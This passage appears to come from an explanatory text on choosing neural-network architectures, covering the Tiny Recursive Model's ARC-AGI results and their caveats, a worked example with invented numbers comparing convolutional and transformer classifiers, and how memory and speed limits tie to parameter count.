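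The search for an activation function requires training many networks, so the comparison with ReLU does not hold computation constant. But Teney and colleagues tuned the other settings for ReLU and reused them for the learned functions, which gave ReLU an advantage. They tested only simple networks, and they leave open how to predict whether an architecture suits a dataset without training a network on it.

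### Small recursive models on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles designed to test how well a system handles new rules. Each puzzle has its own rule for changing one grid of coloured squares into another, and the solver sees two or three examples before applying the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI therefore tests a system on many target functions, with very few examples of each.

In October 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with only 7 million parameters, outscored some of the best-known large language models on these puzzles. TRM, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), solved 44.6% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in that year's ARC Prize contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

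TRM applies one two-layer network repeatedly. The network updates a set of working values six times, then uses them to revise its current answer. It repeats this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. When trained on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, the two-layer version scored 87.4%, while a four-layer version with fewer repetitions scored 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the larger network's lower score to overfitting.

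The best version of TRM depends on the puzzle. One version uses attention to combine information from different squares, and the other uses a layer with fixed weights for each pair of squares, so the layer grows with the grid.

| | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
| TRM with fixed mixing | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% |
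| Earlier model, HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% |

Much of the performance of recursive reasoning models on ARC-AGI comes from training on the examples for each test puzzle. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that these models see a puzzle's examples only during training, not alongside the new grid. The only link between the examples and the new grid is a list of numbers that the model learns for that puzzle. This is not cheating, because the answer for the new grid stays out of training, but the model needs more training before it can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle.

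Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on puzzle identifiers. Their copy of the model solved 40% of 400 puzzles with the correct identifiers and none with blank or random ones. The 40% also depended on voting across the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as versions with rotated grids or different colours. With a single attempt at the original version, the model solved 29.25%.

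ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a similar analysis of HRM, the earlier model on which TRM builds. HRM scored 41% when its training included 560 other puzzles, and still scored 31% when it trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about five points of HRM. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles after training on their examples, so its success was not limited to the public ones.

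TRM's published count of 7 million parameters also leaves out most of the numbers it learns for these puzzles. The model learns a separate list of 512 numbers for each altered version of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, these lists contain about 490 million numbers, 70 times the published count.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) found that adapting TRM to new puzzles required changing the rest of the network as well as learning new identifiers. It also reported that scores on ARC-AGI-2 had so far stayed in single or low double digits.

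Some large models were already ahead of TRM in 2025. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists xAI's Grok 4, with 1.7 trillion parameters, at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and a custom system built on it at 79.6% and 29.4%. By late 2026, the best large models had moved much further ahead. Size alone cannot explain their lead, since DeepSeek R1 was already very large when it scored 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

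### Comparing architectures on a mix of tasks

Since the best architecture depends on the targets, choosing one means testing the candidates on a sample of the problems they will face:

1. List the kinds of problem the learner will face, and estimate how often each will come up.
2. Collect several tasks of each kind, and set some aside for the final comparison.
3. Give each candidate the same data and the same amount of computation, including what it takes to tune the settings.
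4. Plot test error against the number of training examples.
5. Average the errors over the expected mix of tasks, and calculate how uncertain the difference is.

Suppose a firm puts sensors in crates of fruit and trains a new classifier for each customer. Some customers want to detect knocks, which appear as brief patterns anywhere in a recording. Others want to detect slow drift, which requires comparing readings taken hours apart. The firm is choosing between a convolutional network and a transformer, each with 5 million parameters. All the numbers in this example are invented.

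Two networks of the same size can use different amounts of computation. In ARC Prize's comparison, HRM used more computation than the transformer of the same size, which may explain part of its lead. The firm therefore gives both networks the same number of hours on the same hardware.

The firm tunes the settings on a few tasks of each kind, then trains both networks on eight new tasks of each kind. It keeps whole tasks for the final comparison because settings that work well for one group of customers may not suit the next. If one customer supplied several similar tasks, they should all be used either for tuning or for the final comparison. The firm could also test a pretrained model such as TabPFN, provided that its training data did not include the test tasks. The test recordings should be as long as those the firm expects in use, because some networks handle unfamiliar lengths badly.

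The average test errors are:

| Training examples per task | Convolutional, knocks | Transformer, knocks | Convolutional, drift | Transformer, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 6% | 22% | 7% |

If customers typically supply 1,000 examples and 80% of customers want to detect knocks, the convolutional network has an average error of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 26 = 11.6%, and the transformer has 14%. If only half of customers want to detect knocks, the convolutional network's average error rises to 17%, while the transformer's stays at 14%. Their average errors are equal when two thirds of customers want to detect knocks.

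The better choice also depends on the amount of data. If 80% of the tasks are about knocks and customers supply 10,000 examples each, the transformer has the lower average error, at 6.2% against 8.4%.

To find out how certain these differences are, the firm subtracts one network's error from the other's on each task. Suppose that, with 1,000 examples, these differences have a standard deviation of 4 points among the knock tasks and 6 points among the drift tasks. For the mix with 80% knocks, the standard error of the average difference is

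√(0.8² × 4²/8 + 0.2² × 6²/8) ≈ 1.2 points.

The convolutional network leads by 2.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from a lead of 5.1 points to a deficit of 0.3. Eight tasks of each kind are not quite enough to confirm the lead. With 16 of each and the same averages and spreads, the interval would run from a lead of 4.2 points to a lead of 0.6. Testing on more recordings from the same tasks would narrow the interval much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

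If the firm knows in advance which kind of task each customer has, it can use the convolutional network for knocks and the transformer for drift. If 80% of the tasks are knocks and each task has 1,000 examples, the average error would be 9.2%, lower than either network achieves alone.

### When size should decide

Parameter count should decide the choice of model when the model has to fit into limited memory. Each of the firm's networks takes up 10 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 5 megabytes at 8 bits. If the sensors have 8 megabytes of memory, the firm has to use the 8-bit version, and it can rule out a network with 20 million parameters without testing it.

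Size also limits how fast a language model can generate text. To produce each token for a single user, the hardware usually has to read every active weight from memory. At 16 bits per weight, a dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so hardware that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 7 tokens per second. A dense model with 7 billion parameters could reach about 71 tokens per second.

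A model's speed and cost do not always follow its parameter count. TRM has only two layers, but it applies them 672 times over its full 16 rounds. A mixture of experts does less computation than its parameter count suggests, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Running time and cost are therefore better measured directly on the hardware that will run the model.

These limits can narrow the list of candidates before any testing. They can also help the firm choose between two architectures whose errors are too close to separate with the available tasks, since it can reasonably pick the one that is cheaper to run.
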